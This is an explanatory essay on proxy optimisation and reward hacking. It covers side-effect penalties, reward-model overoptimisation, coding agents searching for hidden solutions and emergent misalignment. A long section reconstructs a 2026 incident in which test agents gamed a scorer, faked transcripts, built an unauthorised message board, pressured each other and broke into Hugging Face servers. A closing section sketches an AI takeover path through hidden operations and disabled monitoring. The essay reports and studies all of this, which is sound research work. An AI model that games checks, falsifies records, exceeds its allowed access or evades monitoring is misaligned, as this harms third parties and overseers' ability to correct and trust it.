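### When a useful proxy turns harmful

Suppose a town has 10 units of money to divide between roads, *a*, and clean water, *b*, so that *a* + *b* = 10. The true value of a budget to the town is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit spent on either is worth less than the one before, and spending nothing on either is ruinous. The town hands its budget to an AI system whose objective counts only the roads.

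| Roads, *a* (the proxy) | Water, *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The proxy rises with every row of the table. Up to *a* = 5 it is a good guide to the true value, and a town council that checked the results then would be pleased with its system. After that the true value falls. The last step in the table raises road spending by less than 1 per cent but lowers the true value by about five times as much as the first step raised it. The true value has no minimum, because each further cut of the water budget to a tenth of its size lowers it by roughly another 2.30.

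Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. For example, a content recommendation system's objective might leave out the well-being of its users' community. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. They show that if an AI agent maximises a fixed proxy, the true value will eventually fall below any given level, whatever optimisation method the agent uses, provided two conditions hold.

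1. **Going far enough in any direction is impossible or bad.** More precisely, for every level of value, the achievable states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set.
2. **At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.** Its lowest possible level must be low enough that people would be very badly off before it got there.

The first condition often holds when people get less and less from each extra unit of something, or have to give up more and more to get it. The second is easier to overlook. If we replace the logarithms in the example with square roots, the even split has a value of 4.47 and spending everything on roads still has a value of 3.16, so the loss is limited. The theorem therefore shows which omissions lead to disaster, not that all of them do. Most real losses are limited, so the phrase "without limit" applies to the model, but losing its water would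 still do a town serious harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up can prevent the decline. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are. If the town starts with 2 units in roads, 3 in water and 5 unspent, a robot that cannot change the water budget can raise road spending to 7. The value then rises from 1.79 to 3.04, slightly below the best possible, and does not collapse at the end.

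The other change is to let people update the proxy at regular intervals. The council could reward road spending until *a* reaches 5 and then stop or choose a new objective. Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for people to react. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the town the best outcome it can be sure of.

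The remedy also requires that the robot not interfere with people's ability to change its objective. For loss of control, this requirement matters more than the theorem's main result, because people who notice a bad proxy in time can change it before the results are ruinous.

### Vases, sushi and a price on side effects

The first remedy is to leave everything else as it is, but "everything else" is hard to define. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but could not list everything else the robot might do, such as damaging walls or short-circuiting sockets.

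A robot whose objective covers only its task may cause major damage if doing so improves its performance even slightly. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats reward hacking as a separate problem from side effects. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. In such cases the designer did think of what mattered, but the robot found a way to meet the literal terms of the reward without cleaning.

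One general answer to side effects is to charge the agent for them:

total reward = task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer uses for comparison, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that takes a short cut through a vase with one that must break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the time saved by the short cut is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1. With β at 10, the robot walks round the vase and still makes the omelette. With β at 0.5 it breaks the vase, and with β at 60 it doesn't make the omelette.

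Choosing the baseline is harder. The obvious baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, penalises every irreversible change, including those that other people make. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi is moving along a restaurant conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent with this penalty takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state cannot be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi.

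A second choice is to compare against the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The customer now gets the sushi, but the agent fails another test, in which it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it over the edge. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back on.

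A third choice is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes it, so it gains nothing by undoing its work. Krakovna and colleagues combined this comparison with a measure of how many possible states the agent had made unreachable. An older measure gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to avoid breaking the next ninety-nine. The combination avoided all of these faults in small grid worlds, though its designers did not claim that it solved the whole problem.

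*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) shows that the third baseline can fail when an agent should undo something it has done. If the agent opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, the wind may knock over a vase in the hall. The third baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues called this problem unsolved.

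Doing nothing isn't always safe either, for example when an agent is driving on a motorway. And because small causes can have large effects, an agent that predicts in great detail will find that almost every action changes something, perhaps next month's weather. A high penalty for changing things then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low penalty allows real damage. This problem gets worse as the agent's predictions improve, so the penalty is less dependable for the systems that people worry about most.

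One proposed fix is to keep rewarding the agent as long as its task remains complete, so that it won't undo its work. Lindner and colleagues point out that this gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because being shut down would end the rewards.

### Measuring the rise and the fall

The turning point in the town's budget comes from a formula that somebody chose. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for a turning point in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Companies often train such models with a reward model, a second system that learns from people's preferences to predict which of two answers they would choose. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

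Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its outputs. They then optimised language models against these imperfect copies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the copy scores highest.

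With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty for side effects. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for values up to 60,000.

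Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one against the same reward model, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. This counts against the idea that the problem always grows with the size of the system. The researchers also tried penalising the system for moving away from the original model, and this had much the same effect as stopping training early.

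*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same formula fits methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

These experiments show that the rise and fall is not limited to the boat race. However, the measure that fell was a score that one model gave to another model's answers, and the experiments involved no loss of control.

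### Should there be a limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how far they optimise their systems, because optimising without a limit is liable to end in irreversible loss of control.

The argument begins with two gaps. A trained system never perfectly satisfies its training objective, because its data, capacity and training time are finite, and the objective never perfectly captures what the developer wants. It then uses recent mathematical work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others on what happens when a system optimises hard across such a gap. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the error or in what people really want.

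The school's exam can illustrate the three cases. If ability varies enormously and errors are always small, the top marks go to able applicants however selective the school becomes. Maier and colleagues call this case benign. If a faulty scanner occasionally adds thousands of marks at random, the applicants at the very top of the list are there because of scanner errors, and greater selectivity stops helping. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, greater selectivity does harm, as it would if the largest errors came from cheating and the weakest applicants cheated most.

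Nobody can write down exactly what people want from a general-purpose system, so nobody can check in advance which case applies. Maier and colleagues consider the strong form a "plausible default", because the error can grow in any direction the objective leaves open. They combine this with Bostrom and Omohundro's convergent subgoals and conclude that a heavily optimised agent would tend to resist correction.

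The two gaps are real, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Not knowing how often extreme errors occur is no reason to think they are common, and the remark about many open directions is only a suggestion. The first gap may even help slightly, because a system that falls short of the maximum of a bad objective also stops short of the point where that objective is worst.

Being unable to locate the turning point beforehand doesn't make a limit necessary either. The town council can't locate it, but it can check the water supply every month. Such checks work as long as people can recognise a bad result and the system lets them act on it. Maier and colleagues would answer that a capable agent may prevent people from acting. That is a serious reply, but it rests on the argument about convergent subgoals rather than on Goodhart's law, so it faces all the difficulties that Gallow and Thorstad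 raise.

The proposal is also hard to put into practice, because if the turning point is unknowable, so is the right place for the limit. Stopping early "to leave a safety margin", as proposed, requires some idea of where the danger begins. A regulator who wanted to cap optimisation would also have to decide what unit to measure it in. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more distance than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, and they warn against using distance to compare the two.

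### Coding agents that look for the answer

Coding has since become the main place to observe reward hacking, because automated tests score the agent's work. A programmer describes a feature, and the code the agent writes passes or fails the tests. As agents write more code than anyone can read, the tests may be the only remaining check on it.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the gap between passing the tests and doing the job. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small tool for reading data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as a real user would need them to. An agent that passed every visible test and 70 per cent of the hidden ones would have a gap of 30 percentage points. Every leading agent passed nearly all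 the visible tests, but a gap remained.

The gap was larger for smaller models, which gives some reason to hope that the problem will shrink as models improve. But the gap alone can't distinguish an agent that games the tests from one that isn't good enough to make the features work together.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested agents on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Programmers had fixed each problem long ago, but Gui removed the solutions from the agents' copies of the projects and blocked their access to the internet. Nearly every model tested went looking for the solutions anyway. The agents typically began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for later changes, then the raw storage beneath that history, and finally the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the project or for the hidden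 tests.

Attempts were rare on easy problems and most common on the hardest. Two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, behaved similarly in a chess experiment that Maier and colleagues describe. When told to win against a chess program, they often exploited flaws in the set-up after inferring that the opponent was too strong to beat by legal play.

A single rate of reward hacking for today's models would therefore mean little, since it would depend heavily on task difficulty. Gui chose tasks likely to provoke reward hacking and counted some actions that have innocent uses, such as listing the installed software, so his results may overstate the problem. Still, they suggest that reward hacking could persist as models improve and more tasks become easy for them, because people then give them harder ones.

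### Whether cheating spreads

Cheating on a programming test is a minor fault by itself, but it may spread to other behaviour. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in other ways.

An earlier discovery had made this less surprising. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley's group trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On one interpretation, the model learns to play the sort of character who would write insecure code, and that character behaves badly elsewhere too. If so, a shortcut in a scoring rule can produce behaviour that looks malicious, although nobody involved wanted to harm anyone.

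The interpretation suggests an odd remedy called inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models. Instead of trying to stop the cheating, the trainers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed in these tasks. A person who bluffs at poker doesn't become a liar at work, because the rules of poker permit bluffing. Similarly, a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it that it is a rule-breaker.

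*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to reward hack, but not in models that never learned to. Models that hacked with inoculating instructions scored about as well on alignment as models that never hacked.

The same researchers tried to get this effect without the instructions. They trained a model on invented documents to believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model consistently stated this belief, even in debate and under hostile questioning, but this did not protect it when it learned to hack. Evidently, a model's stated views on cheating do not reliably predict how learning to cheat will affect it.

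### An ordinary bug?

A software engineer might see these failures as ordinary bugs, caused by a bad scoring rule and fixed by writing a better one. For the boat, this is right. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players or adding a little human feedback, and either might well have ended the circling. The coding failures also showed up in testing, where engineers expect to find bugs.

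But fixing a scoring rule doesn't necessarily change what a system tends to do. Like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, Gui's agents were taking a test, and they still searched for the solutions even though he had fixed his bug and the solutions were gone. He thinks they learned to do so in earlier training environments that did leak the answers. If he is right, cleaning up those environments might prevent the habit in future models, but fixing one leak would not stop an existing model from looking for others.

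Dubiński and colleagues tested three methods for removing emergent misalignment: mixing the bad training data with good data, adding good training afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three could produce models that passed the standard tests, but the misbehaviour came back when the researchers changed the test questions to resemble the bad training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for answers to the same questions in a format that looked like computer code, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Training on up to 10,000 good examples afterwards did not reliably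 remove the effect either.

Inoculation had a similar weakness. The inoculating sentence could later trigger the misbehaviour, and so could harmless sentences of a similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, conditions closer to Anthropic's real training.

These experiments were small and artificial, and they trained models directly on examples rather than through reinforcement learning, where models usually learn to cheat. The remedies often removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversation and made it rarer elsewhere. The results don't rule out a thorough fix, but they undermine the assurance that testing will reveal whether a fix has worked, because a model may pass only because the test lacked the cue that triggers the misbehaviour.

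The cue can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained another model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip. The researchers knew to ask about fishing because they had chosen fish dishes for the poisonous recipes.

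## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: agents that broke in to pass a test

Gui's coding agents searched their own disks for the solutions. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents taking a different test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and its long technical report gives the details. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides an outside account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

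### The test and the isolation around it

ExploitGym is a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Under the instructions, agents could use only the intended flaw and would fail if they got the flag in any other way. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

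Some of the tasks are impossible, because a real flaw doesn't always give an attacker a route to the flag. The test's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent are impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Both figures could be right, since an unsolved task may only be very hard, and a model could have answered an impossible one by getting the flag some other way, which OpenAI's version of the test accepted.

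Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. But agents sometimes need to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store. All the agents shared this store, and it was connected to the internet.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced for the test.

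### Warning signs in May and June

The earliest signs came from tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without the internet, which made the task unintentionally impossible. It worked on the task for a long time and tried but failed to get online through the software store. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in the store asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own.

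By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board. A month later agents gained administrator rights over the store, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store this way. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

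On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to become administrators and brought up a fresh copy, which incidentally erased the board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not realise how much the communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave each other messages.

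### How 1,200 isolated agents came to work together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week. One of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the program threw away the output of the flaw the agent had to exploit. It posted a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents were using the board. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

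Within hours the agents had a method for working out the flag for any task. They could have submitted their flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flags. But some of them had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred that the scorer would also check each agent's transcript, the record of what it had done, to confirm that the flag came from the intended flaw. They set about deceiving this second check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

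They explored several ways of doing it, including swapping the target program for an easier one, interfering with the scorer and falsifying their transcripts. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent with far more working time left, and that agent handed out hundreds of jobs. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a job, asking others to wait or vetoing a plan. The signals didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied.

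Some agents gave up their chance of passing. An agent that had already seen its flag expected the scorer to disqualify it, so other agents urged it to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task but might give the group useful information. Several agreed, sometimes under considerable pressure, and their runs ended early.

The agents collected credentials, internet access and information well beyond what any one task required, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected from their argument about convergent subgoals. But many of them did not try to keep running. One wrote that a "sacrifice" was rational because its utility might already be near zero. That fits Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off only so that it can fetch the coffee, better than it fits a survival instinct. Unlike the robot, though, these agents had also started to work for each other's goals.

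### The break-in and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data.

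About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

Wijk and colleagues found that stealing the test answers, the early explanation given in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, was only part of why the agents hacked Hugging Face. They used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The model judged learning about the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful.

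OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the agents' behaviour, but agrees that many agents kept going days after they had the correct flag because of what they believed about the scorer. It concludes that none of this improved their scores.

The attack had mostly stopped before anyone intervened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the attack's leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

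Meanwhile, agents inside OpenAI had gone on to gain administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An alert about unusual activity led staff to them on 19 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the test that day. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection to the break-in on 21 July. It later shut down the research model and delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

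Correction failed mainly because people didn't understand what they were seeing, much as in Wiener's bottle factory. OpenAI could have stopped the run in June, and it stopped the test in July soon after an alert exposed what the agents were doing. However, erasing the board in early July gained it only a couple of days. Shutting down an agent also doesn't remove what it has left for later ones. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model, which had recovered code and key material that earlier agents had left in the store.

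### The four causes that OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It found evidence that training had reinforced the reward hacking and the unauthorised communication.

To look for that evidence, OpenAI used AI monitors to review records of earlier training, including each model's actions, final outputs and chain of thought, the notes in which it reasons before acting. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, so training made that kind of behaviour more likely. The monitors also found that agents probed their surroundings for hidden files, network settings and similar openings increasingly often during a training run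 that contributed to the research model.

The overall rate at which agents contacted each other without permission stayed roughly level during the training run, but more serious contact, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of legitimate exercises in which models learned to divide up work using a tool made for that purpose.

OpenAI had trained the research model to keep going, because a model that gives up easily is of little use for long projects. The company's evidence that this persistence contributed to the attack comes from the test. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had solved, which makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, though this may be partly because they had longer to find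 it.

OpenAI supports the last cause, agents adopting each other's goals, only with examples. In one, an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training in collaboration might explain why they treated messages from other agents as instructions. The three investigators were not asked to look into this, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

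Rewards for particular acts of cheating, together with a rising rate of similar acts, are good evidence that training strengthened the tendency to cheat. This evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the attack. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without one of the causes and give it the same test.

### How far to trust the two investigations

OpenAI investigated itself and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not see its report before publication and did not verify it. The technical report concentrates on what the agents did. It leaves to a separate review the question of why staff let the June run continue. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says the company's first disclosure was a PR announcement before it was an admission of fault. ITPro's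 *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. The later report includes some embarrassing facts, among them the advice not to stop the run on 27 June, so dismissing it as publicity would be unfair.

OpenAI gave the outside investigators unusual access but set limits on it. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted their examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training incidents in May and most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to request data rather than search for it themselves.

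OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, and it let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also admit that, while drafting, they were aware that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

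A more serious limitation is that Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When it summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project under an innocent description, it didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

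The transcripts weren't completely reliable either. About 7 per cent contained entries that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer, and the investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler fakes.

The size of the incident is therefore better established than the reasons for it. The message count comes from a copy of the board. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The figures on motive depend on a model's interpretation of long, cryptic notes, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications closely.

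### Did the agents act without malice?

Nothing in either investigation suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. The damage was no use to them, and they would presumably have left the company alone if they had understood how the scorer worked. But they could still have acted out of indifference or ignorance, or knowingly broken rules.

The agents didn't know how OpenAI would score them. This explains why the attack was pointless, but it doesn't excuse the break-in, because they had good information about what they were allowed to do. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents recognised their behaviour as unintended. Many of the agents stated in their reasoning that it was, and the investigators found none that had decided hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server.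 Another wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent declined to get involved when it found a Hugging Face account that another agent was probably using to upload malicious datasets. It described this as malicious activity and decided to stay out of it. Another agent had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but did neither because of the ethical risk, though it kept using its stolen credentials. A different agent found that it could send email from someone else's account and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent and dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

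Pure indifference would not have produced these limits. The agents most resemble the courier who blocked the fire exit to finish his round. Some acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and the evidence is strong enough to say that they knowingly broke a rule. It doesn't establish that all 700 did. The sample was small, some agents may have taken part only briefly, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what drives its behaviour.

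The agents' dishonesty doesn't make them malicious, since a courier can lie about where he parked without wishing anyone harm. They gave malicious files harmless descriptions, faked entries in their transcripts and looked for ways round security filters. Nearly all of this was aimed at automated checks, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. A search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a human to what others were doing, and between three and six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting some exposed credentials wasn't its task.

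OpenAI has some evidence that repeating a rule can help even when agents already know it. After the incident it built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's released products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, however, so the instructions may not account for the whole drop. Firmer instructions had a similar effect on Grok 4 in Palisade's shutdown experiments. The agents probably considered the rule but gave it too little weight, and prominent instructions may lead them to give it more.

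### Most of a takeover, or a badly run test?

Cotra's published personal assessment is far more alarming than the report she helped to write. To her, the attack feels more than halfway from the reward hacks that were publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She bases this on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how far they went to falsify records.

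The rest of the path, as she describes it, would begin with agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They would disable the systems that might detect it and draw in newer, more capable models as the company built them. The company would hand over more of its work to these AI systems, and governments and armed forces would come to depend on them too. She expects leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months.

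The events of 19 July give her some support. Inside OpenAI's systems, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder trying to stay hidden would want those credentials. But OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to stop the tool from detecting their activity, and the alert that exposed the agents had gone off more than two hours before they read the secrets.

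But "halfway" is misleading, because the remaining steps are unlike the ones already taken. A takeover of this kind would require agents to hide from people looking for them and to keep a common aim after their tasks were over. The agents on the board did neither. They worked to fool an automated scorer, overwrote each other's files and lost most of their organisation when the coordinators' runs ended. Cotra accepts that they made little effort to be secretive, but replies that they could easily have done so if they had been concerned about human investigators. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what the agents would have done in a situation they weren't in.

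The opposite reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. A sceptic can add that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards, that the supposedly isolated agents shared a service connected to the internet, and that staff dismissed a clear warning two weeks before the attack. All of these problems have ordinary remedies. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

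This reading explains very well why the attack succeeded, but it is less convincing about why the agents attempted it, because missing safeguards allow bad behaviour without creating a reason for it. Impossible tasks aren't unusual either, since the agents that first tried to get round the restrictions in May were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file. OpenAI concedes that it can't ensure that every problem has a proper solution in training on this scale. The company also can't prevent its customers from asking for things that can't be done.

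Whether the attack was an outlier also depends on what other agents do. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards of several kinds since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also note reports of such boards in incidents with other companies' agents. This makes it harder to blame the whole episode on one software store, although creating a message board is much less serious than attacking another company.

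Further experiments could help decide between the two readings. The easiest would be to repeat the test in a properly sealed environment and tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. If the attack came from a badly set task, the agents should submit their flags and stop. If groups of agents kept gathering credentials and access after that, their aims would extend beyond the test, as Cotra fears.

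Another experiment would keep the impossible tasks, restore all the safeguards of a released product, and count the agents that try to break out as well as those that succeed. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the best evidence the sceptics have. But if 1,000 agents in a very large batch would otherwise have tried, 10 still would, and a single agent was enough to start the board. It is still unknown whether those 10 could recruit the others, which depends on how often agents with normal instructions refuse a request from another agent.

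The most informative experiment would replace the automated scorer with human reviewers. The agents in July tried hard to deceive whatever they thought would grade them, but hardly tried to deceive people. If they deceived human reviewers just as readily, Cotra's reply would be much stronger, because it would show that deception of people, the one obvious thing missing from the July attack, was missing only because no person was grading.

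## Social media ranking and the 2010 Flash Crash: harm from optimising systems already in use

Experimental agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. By then, businesses had been running simpler automated systems for years, and writers on AI risk often cite two of them as precedents. One is the ranking of posts on social media, whose effects researchers still dispute. The other is automated trading, which on 6 May 2010 helped send US share prices into a steep fall and then most of the way back within about half an hour.

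### How a feed ranks posts

A social media company has far more posts to show than anyone will read. Early feeds simply showed the newest posts from the accounts a user followed. A ranked feed estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

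The weights given to likes and comments can determine which post ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. For a provocative political post, the chances are 5 per cent and 4 per cent. If likes and comments count equally, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.21 to the political post's 0.09. If a comment counts thirty times as much as a like, the political post ranks higher, with 1.25 to the photo's 0.50, even though nobody instructed the system to favour arguments.

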